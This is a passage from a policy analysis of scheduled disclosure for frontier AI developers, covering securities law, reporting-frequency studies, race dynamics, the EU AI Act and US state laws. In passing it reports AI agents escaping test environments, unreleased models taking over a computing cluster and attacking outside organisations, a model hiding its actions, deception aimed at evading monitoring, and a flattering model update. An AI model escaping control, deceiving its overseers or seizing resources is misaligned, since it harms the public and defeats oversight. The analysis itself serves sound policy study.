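On 4 December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted to recommend that companies define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report material uses of it, both internal and consumer-facing (Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). The SEC still had no AI-specific rules by May 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026), so companies were relying on the general rules about materiality and misleading statements. Partnership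 on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from July, is meant to help companies decide what material information about AI belongs in their formal reports.

### Harm to investors and harm to the public

The two plans differ most in whose losses count. Strauss and colleagues would make a company report when AI meaningfully affects its operations, customers, legal compliance or financial results, and they explicitly reject "an abstract AI capability" as the test. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (2025), Strauss and O'Reilly contrast a story about runaway superintelligence with one about commercial technology shaped by the search for profit, and write that only the second belongs in corporate filings.

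One advantage of copying securities disclosure is that investors, courts and company boards already know how to argue about materiality, whereas a compute threshold needs constant revision, as Americans for Responsible Innovation admits. A materiality test also covers banks and insurers that cause harm with AI they didn't build, which a law for frontier developers would miss.

But it works badly for the harms that frontier forecasters care about most. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a model with a 1% chance of contributing to $100 billion of damage next year, mostly to hospitals and other people's computer systems. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion. If lawsuits and lost business would cost the company 5% of the damage, its own expected loss is $50 million, or 0.005% of its value. Courts don't apply a fixed percentage, but the company's lawyers could easily argue that a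 reasonable investor wouldn't care.

The gap gets wider for the worst disasters. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so as owners, they lose no more in a catastrophe that costs the world $10 trillion than in one that destroys only the company.

The interests of investors and the public sometimes conflict. A model that is unusually good at breaking into software is dangerous to the public but valuable to the company selling it. A disclosure test based on what matters to investors may lead the company to announce such a model quickly, but as a commercial success.

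Investors care about public harm once it costs the company money. Any shareholder would have wanted to know when Washington made Anthropic disable Fable 5 in June 2026. By then everyone else wanted to know too, so telling investors would not have given early warning. The closest Strauss and colleagues come to early warning is their list of signs that a company should consider filing an 8-K, which includes changes to a model's safeguards and unusual shifts in the rate of harmful outputs or successful jailbreaks. This information would help a risk forecaster, but under the proposal the company would publish it only if it turned out to matter to its business.

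### What Anthropic's listing changes

Strauss and colleagues thought the biggest obstacle was that OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies, which must obey anti-fraud rules but don't file regular reports. They blame the JOBS Act of 2012, which raised the threshold for reporting from 500 shareholders to 2,000 (or 500 who are not wealthy "accredited" investors) and excluded employees paid in shares from the count. An investment vehicle that pools money from many people can also count as one shareholder. The researchers would count the people behind such vehicles individually, narrow the exemption for employees, and limit how much a company can raise privately before it has to report.

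Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 removed this obstacle for one of the two companies without any change in the law. Its prospectus and later filings are therefore a test of what outsiders can learn about a frontier developer from the disclosures that ordinary securities law requires.

The law requires a prospectus to cover the business, the accounts, and the material risks of buying the shares. For an AI developer, those risks should include the risk that its models cause harm and bring lawsuits or government action. The standard forms have no item for the date a training run began, interim evaluation results, or a list of models that only employees can use. A company must include such facts only if they are material to investors, or if leaving them out would make another of its statements misleading.

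A warning that "our models could be misused" would be just as accurate a month before a dangerous test result as a month after it. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so it shouldn't change a forecast. A forecaster can learn more from a company's audited accounts. Spending on computing power gives a rough idea of how much training and research the company can afford, although the figures don't separate one model from another.

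However, repeating an old warning can create legal trouble for a company. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed users' data, and its parent, Alphabet, then told investors in its 10-Q filings that its risk factors had not materially changed. Investors sued, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let much of the case go ahead, partly because a company can mislead people by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. A listed AI developer might face a similar suit if it warned that its agents "could" escape their test environments when some already had. This is probably the most useful thing securities law adds for forecasters, because a company takes a legal risk if it wrongly states in a quarterly filing that nothing has changed.

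The Mythos Preview timeline shows how little warning the forms would otherwise give. Suppose Anthropic had been a large listed company in early 2026, with a financial year ending in December. Its 10-K would have been due on 2 March, six days after staff began using the model, which was too soon for the company to report much about it. The next 10-Q would have been due on 11 May, 34 days after the public announcement.

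Anthropic could have filed an 8-K between scheduled reports. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised event on a company's systems that puts those systems or their data at risk, and counts a series of related events as one incident. An AI agent breaking out of a secured computer might meet that definition, and so might a few dozen smaller incidents taken together. But Anthropic would have had to file only if the incidents were material to investors, and they seem to have cost the company very little.

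Listing also means that investors could now sue Anthropic over a materially false claim in a document it publishes voluntarily, such as a system card or risk report. The main anti-fraud rule covers public statements as well as formal filings. That should discourage outright falsehoods, but it could also lead the company's lawyers to cut candid passages, such as Anthropic's admissions about its early Mythos versions. Forecasters would then lose a lot of useful information.

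### Does reporting more often help?

The United States began requiring annual reports in 1934, half-yearly reports in 1955 and quarterly reports in 1970, and many companies reported more often before they had to. Economists have used these differences to study the effects of more frequent reporting.

*The Effect of Reporting Frequency on the Timeliness of Earnings* (Butler, Kraft and Weiss, 2007) used 28,824 observations of how often American companies reported between 1950 and 1973 to study how quickly share prices reflected earnings news. It found little difference between companies that reported quarterly and those that reported half-yearly. Prices reflected the news faster when companies chose to switch to quarterly reports, but not when the SEC forced them to switch.

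One explanation is that investors learned little from compulsory reports because they already had other sources of news. Forecasters of AI risk have fewer alternatives before a launch, so they could well learn more from such reports. The difference between voluntary and compulsory disclosure is still a reason for caution. Companies that volunteer may be those with the most to say, so Anthropic's risk reports and automation figures may give too hopeful an idea of what a reluctant developer would file.

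Fu, Kraft and Zhang (2012) reached a more favourable result in *Financial Reporting Frequency, Information Asymmetry, and the Cost of Equity*. Using American data from 1951 to 1973, they found that more frequent reports reduced the advantage that better-informed investors had over others and lowered the return that shareholders demanded, which makes it cheaper for a company to raise money. The results were similar for companies that had no choice about the change. A company can therefore benefit from reporting more often, but a confidential filing under the blueprint would not bring this benefit because investors would never see it.

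The main counterargument is that frequent reports make managers short-sighted. Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues (2014) model this mathematically in *How Frequent Financial Reporting Can Cause Managerial Short-Termism*. In their model, a manager chooses between projects that pay off early and better ones that take longer, and investors can't see which kind the manager has picked. If some shareholders expect to sell soon, the manager cares about the share price after the next report, when a long project looks disappointing. More frequent reports therefore push managers towards quick results. But they also discourage managers from starting bad projects, so the best frequency depends on which effect is larger.

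In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018) studied American companies that moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. Investment at these companies fell relative to companies whose schedule stayed the same. The researchers call the drop economically large and think short-sighted management explains it best.

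British evidence doesn't show that quarterly reporting reduces investment. Companies listed in the UK had to publish quarterly statements from 2007, and the government dropped the requirement in 2014. In *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017) found that the rule had no significant effect on investment when it was introduced. Fewer than 10% of companies had stopped quarterly reporting by the end of 2015. Those that stopped didn't invest more afterwards, but fewer analysts followed them.

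The difference may be because the British rule was less demanding, since companies could satisfy it with a short description and few numbers. The American studies cover companies from more than fifty years ago. Neither the British nor the American evidence is much of a guide to how an AI developer would respond. A fall in investment would also have different effects. Shareholders lose when a company cuts a profitable long-term project, but the public might benefit if an AI developer put off a risky one. The public would lose if the developer cut slow safety research because it wouldn't produce results by the next report.

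The mechanism in Gigler and colleagues' model depends on a share price that reacts to the report. Confidential filings would largely remove that reaction, along with much of the discipline that public reports provide. A developer might still time its decisions to suit the regulator, for example by waiting until the day after a quarterly cut-off to hand more research over to AI. The blueprint would make this fairly pointless, because it would require the company to report such a material change within four business days.

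In September 2025 President Trump proposed letting American companies report every six months instead of every quarter, an idea the Long-Term Stock Exchange had also promoted. Strauss and colleagues were not very worried, because they think what a company reports matters more than how often, and they asked for stronger event-driven reports in exchange. The quarterly report, the 10-Q, was still in use in May 2026, when Mayer Brown reviewed how companies were discussing AI in it.

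Moving from quarterly to half-yearly reports would matter more for AI than Strauss and colleagues suggest. With a 40-day publication delay, the newest data are on average 85 days old in a quarterly series and 130 days old in a half-yearly one. At METR's doubling time of 129 days, the quarterly figures would be too low by a factor of about 1.6 on average, and the half-yearly figures by a factor of 2. Just before a new half-yearly report, the factor would be more than 3. A company's accounts rarely change that fast. A slower SEC schedule would not change the blueprint, which calls for its own quarterly filings and leaves the exact deadlines to later rulemaking.

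### Borrowing the penalties as well as the forms

The easiest part of securities disclosure to copy is personal certification of filings. Under the blueprint, each developer must name an officer responsible for its safety framework, but nobody has to sign the quarterly filings. If the chief executive had to certify them, the company would need a reliable way to pass news of incidents up from its engineers. This would cost little compared with running the tests.

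The blueprint is also more lenient than securities law, since it penalizes companies only for statements they know are false, not for reckless falsehoods. Leniency may be reasonable while the measures are new and companies are bound to make mistakes. Later, the same rule would protect a developer that deliberately avoided checking whether its figures were right.

Private lawsuits are harder to carry over from securities law to AI. Investors can sue over a misleading 10-K because they can point to a fall in the share price and claim their losses. Someone harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack would have a much harder time showing that a misleading quarterly filing caused the damage, especially if the filing was confidential. The blueprint at least leaves that person free to sue under state law, and the company could not use compliance with the federal rules as a defense.

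Regulation Fair Disclosure applies least well to AI risk. Telling every investor at once is fair, because anyone who hears first can profit at the others' expense. But if a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, telling everyone at once helps attackers as much as defenders, so a developer has good reason to first warn the people who can fix the flaws. Those people may now also learn something that would move Anthropic's share price, and insider-trading law can bar them from trading on it.

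## The case against scheduled disclosure, and the case that it is too weak

Critics of scheduled disclosure worry that regular reports would help attackers, reveal a developer's plans and push its rivals to go faster. Other critics think the reports would change very little, because a regulator that reads about a danger still needs the power to act on it.

### What rivals could learn

Belfield's list includes the expected end date of training, which gives a rough idea of when a model will launch. A breakdown of computing power would show whether a company was relying more on pre-training or on reinforcement learning. A reader commenting on Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* thought it would be hard to get the benefits of transparency without leaking sensitive information to other labs and hostile states, and asked whether compulsory disclosure might drive models underground.

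The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, considers these concerns manageable. It argues that most or all of the leading American and Chinese developers probably understand the general technical metrics already, so publishing them wouldn't change who is ahead. It makes an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign companies don't have. It also argues that the public interest in figures about a particular company's automated research outweighs commercial secrecy. But it wants companies to publish the figures voluntarily, and would use the law only for matters such as risk management and incidents.

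A developer can hide some of its strategy by reporting percentages instead of totals, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes for autonomous research. But rivals can sometimes work out the totals. If they estimate from a company's accounts that it can perform 3 × 10²⁶ operations a quarter, and the company reports using 30% of them for pre-training, they can calculate that pre-training took about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic's stock-market listing makes such estimates easier.

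Publishing after the launch would protect the release date completely, but the public would then get no early warning.

### Warnings that speed up a race

A developer that reports a dangerous ability also reveals that its model is capable enough to have that ability. OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models how a competitor might respond to such a warning.

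In the model, a lab may find verifiable evidence that its AI is dangerous. If it publishes a warning, defenders can reduce the risk of an accident, but a rival may make its next big investment sooner. Even though the warning contains no technical details, the rival can infer that the lab is more likely to be advanced, because advanced labs are more likely to find dangerous abilities. In Ding's numerical example, the rival starts out 22% sure that the lab has reached an advanced stage. If every lab had to publish dangerous findings, such a finding would raise this to 70%, above the 60% threshold at which the rival speeds up.

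When publication is voluntary, advanced labs stay silent more often because they have more to lose if a rival speeds up. In one version of the example, 18% of advanced labs publish a dangerous finding, compared with 28% of other labs. This lowers the rival's estimate after a warning to exactly 60%, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. On balance, the warnings still make an accident slightly less likely.

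Compulsory publication would stop advanced labs from hiding their findings, which is normally a good reason to have a schedule. With Ding's numbers, however, publication would make the rival speed up every time. The chance of an accident would rise from 3.6% to 3.8%, because the faster race would add more risk than the defenders removed. If labs instead had to report confidentially to a smaller group of defenders, the rival would learn nothing and the chance would fall to 3.2%.

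These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how cautious the rival is. If the rival sped up only when it was more than 70% sure, compulsory publication would never trigger a race, and the chance of an accident would fall to 3.0%, lower than under confidential reporting.

There is little evidence on whether disclosure encourages racing. Ding points out that no one can tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI did start a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. So keeping reports secret wouldn't prevent racing if the news leaked.

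In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind, and falling behind led them to take more risks. A published report could therefore make a company more reckless by showing that it was behind, or less reckless by correcting its mistaken belief that it was behind.

### Thieves and attackers

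Thieves can learn from a notice that training has finished that there is a new model to steal. Belfield's list also covers the location and security of the cluster. A detailed incident report on how an agent escaped may also help someone repeat the attack. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is cautious about new regulation but supports compulsory reporting of serious incidents inside labs. Lorica questions, however, how much of that information should be public.

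Tiered access works well here because forecasters don't need most of what an attacker wants. They need to know that an agent escaped, how often this has happened, what the agent did and whether monitoring detected it. They don't need details of the software flaw it used, at least until someone has fixed it. Anthropic handled the flaws that Mythos Preview found similarly, sending details of unpatched ones through coordinated disclosure.

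A government office that holds every developer's confidential filings would be a target for spies. The risk would be smaller if the most sensitive records stayed at each company and examiners read them there.

### The burden, and the incentive not to look

The paperwork would be cheap for a frontier developer. The government estimated that the Biden-era reporting rule would have taken each company about 330 hours a year, which is about $100,000 at $300 an hour. The Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint covers only developers that spend at least $100 million on training, so the paperwork would add at most about 0.1% to that spending.

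The more serious problem is that the report takes time from the few people who can run the tests. If each of them spent two weeks a quarter on it, the company would lose about 15% of its testing time. Reusing results for several regulators would help if the regulators agreed on a format.

A duty to publish bad results also gives a developer a reason not to look for them. In the invented case, the interim test has a 26% chance of a positive result. If a positive result would delay the launch and cost the developer $200 million, running the test costs it $52 million on average, plus computing. The developer would rather skip the test unless skipping it cost more than that or a negative result were worth a lot to it.

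Protecting truthful reports from penalties, as the Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint would, helps a little. But it can't stop customers from leaving or a regulator from delaying the launch, and a dangerous result should have consequences. Naming the tests in advance helps more. However, a schedule can't specify the open-ended exploration in which staff find unexpected problems, so the incentive not to look would remain strongest there.

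### Who gets to read the reports

Most of these replies take information away from the public and give it to a smaller group. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in August about the government's unpublished framework for testing models: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," quoted in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The organization's own blueprint would keep most filings confidential. The two positions are compatible, because a government can publish its rules without publishing each company's answers. But a forecaster who could read only the rules would know what counts as a danger sign without knowing whether any company had seen one.

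IFP generally prefers public disclosure because it lets outside experts model the trends and publish forecasts. More readers can also catch more mistakes. Transformer's article cites an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI's tests missed the problem, and outside experts might have spotted it.

There are at least three ways to give outsiders something:

| What the public gets | What an outsider could estimate | What an outsider would still miss |
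|---|---|---|
| Every company's full report | Each company's progress, oversight and risk | Anything the schedule doesn't cover |
| Averages or totals across companies | The direction and rough speed of the whole industry | Which company is ahead, and by how much |
| Forecasts by vetted people who have read the reports | The overall risk, if the forecasters are any good | The evidence behind the forecast |

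An average can hide a large jump at one company. Suppose AI leads 10% of the research at each of five companies, and the average then rises to 14%. Every company may have gained four percentage points, or one may have jumped to 30% while the others stayed at 10%. The second possibility is much more alarming. A government could fix this by also publishing the highest figure without naming the company.

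Averages can also arrive too late. At METR's doubling time of 129 days, a capability figure published by the government once a year with no delay would understate current capability by a factor of 2.7 on average, and by a factor of about 7 just before the next report.

Vetted forecasters could read the filings under a confidentiality agreement and publish only probabilities. METR's researchers already have close to employee-level access at Anthropic. Outsiders couldn't check the forecasters' reasoning, but they could score the forecasts over time and learn how much to trust them.

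These forecasters could also protect individual companies by forecasting for the whole industry. If each of five companies independently has a 6% chance of building a dangerous model, the chance that at least one will do so is 27%. If a test result then raises one company's chance to 53%, the chance for the group rises to 63%. The public would learn that the danger had increased, but not which company's result had increased it.

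Rivals would still learn something from this. Each company knows its own results, so it could tell when the bad news came from one of the other four. As long as dangerous abilities are a sign of progress, competitors can learn from a forecast meant to warn the public. Still, this would reveal much less than full publication and be much more useful to outsiders than confidential filings alone.

### Information without power

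On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. They argued that companies' voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. AI agents had repeatedly escaped human control over the summer. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked other organisations.

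The signatories want the government to set enforceable safety standards and require independent audits. They also want more examination of models before companies use them internally or release them, and they want states to remain free to pass stricter laws. They complain that companies decide how much to reveal in voluntary reports and can't be trusted to write their own safety rules, but they don't object to disclosure itself.

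The invented case partly supports them, since the interim test reduced the expected loss only because the regulator could order preparations. Without that power, the test reduces the loss only if somebody else acts. A confidential report to a regulator with no powers helps nobody, but a public report can still help because a hospital or software company can prepare on its own.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes giving the government emergency powers as well as information. Officials could temporarily halt the development, internal use or release of a model. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

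### A wait before a model helps build the next one

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that it was time "to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation", as Quartz (2026) reported. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and evaluators based inside each company would check its safety practices. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

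Amodei's most distinctive proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

A wait would make disclosure more useful if it were long enough for outsiders to learn about a model before it helped to build its successor. On the same assumptions as for launches, a quarterly report published 30 days after the quarter ends would arrive within a 60-day wait only a third of the time, and never within a 14-day wait. The risk assessment at first internal use, which Amodei also proposes, would suit such a wait much better.

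Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, likes the idea but thinks the wait is too short. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other.

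Four months is long enough for one extra quarterly report. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) also wants companies to stop, and says the 14-day offer is so inadequate that it leaves him almost speechless.

### Evidence before rules

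Supporters of disclosure reply that governments can't write good rules for something they don't understand. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, have argued that deliberative regulation is impossible if even many experts have no idea what companies are building. Kokotajlo also signed the September letter, so a person can want both more evidence and binding rules.

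In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, Daniel Castro is more sceptical. He sees no empirical basis for putting odds on human extinction, and wants governments to fund testing, monitoring and safety research instead of slowing development. IFP takes a position in between and suggests agreeing in advance on thresholds at which companies would move resources away from risky automated research. People who disagree about whether AI will ever reach a threshold could still agree on what to do if it did.

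Disclosure would help set these thresholds, but collecting evidence takes time, and models would keep improving in the meantime. Lifland accepts that the science of risk assessment is too weak to prevent disputes over blocking models, but would still rather leave those decisions to a government than to the companies. A reasonable compromise would be to create the reporting duties and a narrow emergency power together, and set the detailed thresholds later.

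### Terms without definitions

Even a law with penalties is hard to enforce if it is unclear what the law covers. In a detailed markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) complains that several duties in OpenAI's federal proposal depend on "severe risk", which the proposal never defines. There is also no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. OpenAI proposes that the government develop these measurements later with the companies it would be measuring.

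Lorica gives an example of the difficulty. If a coding agent improves part of a company's training software, does that count as recursive self-improvement? What if the agent also runs experiments and picks the best results?

The definition of an incident could take years to settle. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and Khan writes that four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition. Europe already requires reports of serious AI incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives uncertainty about that requirement's scope as a possible reason OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared code.

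Vague rules about secrecy cause similar problems. Under OpenAI's proposal, a company would write its own report and redact anything it considered a security risk or a trade secret. Khan proposes specifying the exact contents and frequency of the reports, having someone settle disputes over redactions, and giving a regulator the complete version to check for omissions.

Scheduled disclosure can begin before all of this is in place. Dates, named test results and the share of computing power used for particular kinds of work are easier to define than "severe risk". They would provide less direct evidence of danger, but a company would find it harder to argue that it had nothing to report.

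### Sacks and regulatory capture

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Sacks argues that the plan would impose fixed costs that big labs can absorb but startups can't, and that it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

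This objection is stronger against licensed testing and resident evaluators than against quarterly reports, which are cheap by comparison. A high spending threshold would also exempt most small developers, although Khan warns that a startup would still face a sudden "tollbooth" when it reached the frontier. The waiting period is harder to describe as a favour to big companies, because it would mainly burden whichever company had the strongest new model, and at present that is unlikely to be a startup.

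Companies could also capture the system by shaping the measurements. Khan argues that if firms help design the benchmark for recursive self-improvement, they help decide what counts as dangerous, even if Congress writes a neutral law. Publishing the methods and giving the government the final say would reduce this risk.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's reply that companies should face both liability and regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, because he thinks liability alone doesn't give companies the right incentives. A lawsuit also can't undo a catastrophe. People who sue over smaller harms need evidence of what the company knew and when, and a dated report could provide some of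 it.

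## What existing law already puts on a schedule

Large AI developers must already submit several kinds of report to governments by set deadlines, some of which fall before a model's launch. The European Union's AI Act and a California law are in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Together, these laws tie deadlines to milestones, calendar dates and events. Most of what they require before a launch is confidential, so regulators learn more from it than the public does.

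### Europe's two-week notice

The EU has the earliest deadline. A developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act presumes once training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The notice is due within two weeks after the model meets this condition "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's official text of *Article 52*. Recital 112 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explains that developers can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, because training takes a lot of planning and they set the compute aside in advance. On a straightforward reading, a company that reserves the compute in January for a run in February must notify the Commission in January.

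The notice has to show that the model meets the condition, usually with a compute figure. It doesn't have to cover the capabilities the developer expects, its testing plans, or most of the other items on Belfield's list. A developer can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody reported.

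The threshold is low for a frontier developer. The cluster in the earlier example, which performs 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, passes 10²⁵ in about three. Developers will therefore have to notify the Commission of every frontier model, and the Commission will learn from each notice that a model is coming but very little about whether it is unusually dangerous.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. In principle this list could give the public months of warning, but Article 52 sets no deadline for adding a model. The Commission also has to protect trade secrets when it publishes the list, and a developer could reasonably claim that the existence of an unannounced model is a trade secret.

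The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. That is hard to reconcile with a duty to give notice before training ends. The two are consistent if the duty applies to models that a developer intends to sell in Europe, but then a developer that says it hasn't decided could argue that it doesn't have to give notice yet. A company with a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which it has no plans to release, might never have to notify EU regulators.

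Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The Model Report

The Act leaves much of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act.

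A signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model with systemic risk on the European market. The report describes the model, its training, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and explains why the developer decided to go ahead. It also includes any reports by outside evaluators.

If the AI Office considers that a developer is acting in good faith, and the developer has sent an interim version, the developer can take up to 15 more business days to submit the full report. The AI Office may then get the full evidence three weeks after customers get the model. This delay is shorter than Greenblatt's month after release, but the evidence would still arrive too late for a regulator who might have wanted to delay the launch.

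A developer must send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed or if the developer will launch a more capable one within a month. With launches as frequent as Google's in the autumn of 2026, the second exception could apply for months, though each new model would need its own report. The developer must also update a report whenever it has good reason to think its original argument for accepting the risks no longer holds.

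The Code's closest equivalent to interim checkpoints is its rule on lighter tests, under which a developer has to run quick evaluations, such as automated benchmarks, throughout a model's life at trigger points it defines beforehand. These can be dates, amounts of training compute or stages of development, so a developer could satisfy the Code with something like the old rule of testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute.

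The developer doesn't have to send anyone the test results when it gets them. The AI Office can read the trigger points in the developer's safety framework and can demand information, so it could ask for a result the day after a test was due. If it doesn't ask, it will probably first read about these tests in the Model Report.

Serious incidents have separate deadlines. A developer has 2 days to make an initial report if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights to another computer), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

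The public gets much less. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive material.

### Three states with nearly the same law

The quarterly federal notices that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 never took effect, so American developers must submit their scheduled reports to states. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) came first. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy much of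 the California text word for word.

All three laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, which closes the loophole in the 2024 federal proposal.

Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell does not qualify, however dangerous its model is. If it released that model, it would have to publish the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and restrictions on them, and a way to contact the laboratory, none of which would help a forecaster much.

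A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far it involved outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card. The summaries are due before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and each developer sets its own criteria for substantial modification.

The law defines deployment as making a model available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company that lets a few customers use a model for their own work has therefore deployed it and must publish its report, even if it hasn't announced the model. In its policy, Anthropic promised a discussion of risks at "public" deployment but didn't specify whether that included such limited releases.

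### Summaries of internal use

The scheduled reporting requirement in these laws applies to models that only employees can use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer has to send the state a summary "of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. In California the developer specifies the alternative schedule, while in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to it.

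The word "any" weakens the duty, because the laws require a developer to summarise the assessments it has made but don't fix how often it must make them. The developer can't ignore the risk of internal use, since it must publish a framework describing how it assesses that risk and can be fined for breaking that framework. But if the framework calls for only one assessment a year, three of the four quarterly summaries might be empty, and the regulator couldn't tell whether the developer had found nothing alarming or hadn't looked.

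California's legislators deliberately made the summaries confidential. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they amended the bill to take assessments of internal models out of the public disclosures. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to incidents that cause actual harm.

### What counts as an incident

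That last change matters a lot for forecasting. In all three states, the theft of a frontier model's weights or a loss of control is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. These laws would not require a report if a foreign government stole a model and nobody had yet been hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about is also a critical safety incident, but a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

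Only one category covers warning signs that have not hurt anyone. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A few of the early Mythos incidents, in which the model tried to hide what it had done, might qualify. The escape from a secured computer probably would not, because a simulated user had told the model to attempt it as a test. Even OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which unreleased models attacked other organisations, would qualify only if the models had also deceived OpenAI.

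The states differ most in how quickly they want these reports and in what happens afterwards:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but the framework and audits a year later |
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
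| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that one occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

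New York and Illinois deal better with a developer that is slow to reach a conclusion, because their deadlines start when the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief, even if it hasn't formally decided anything.

Illinois is the only state that requires an audit. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the developer. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the lead auditor must sign the audit report. The developer then has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy. The audit checks whether the developer complied with the law, so a developer that followed its own framework could pass even with a very dangerous model.

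New York's advantage is that its rules can change without a new law. The final version of the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, gives the new office rulemaking power (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office may consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could ask for interim test results, or for notice when staff first use a new model. The law also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years, but this covers only the company's identity, owners and contacts, not its models.

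### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

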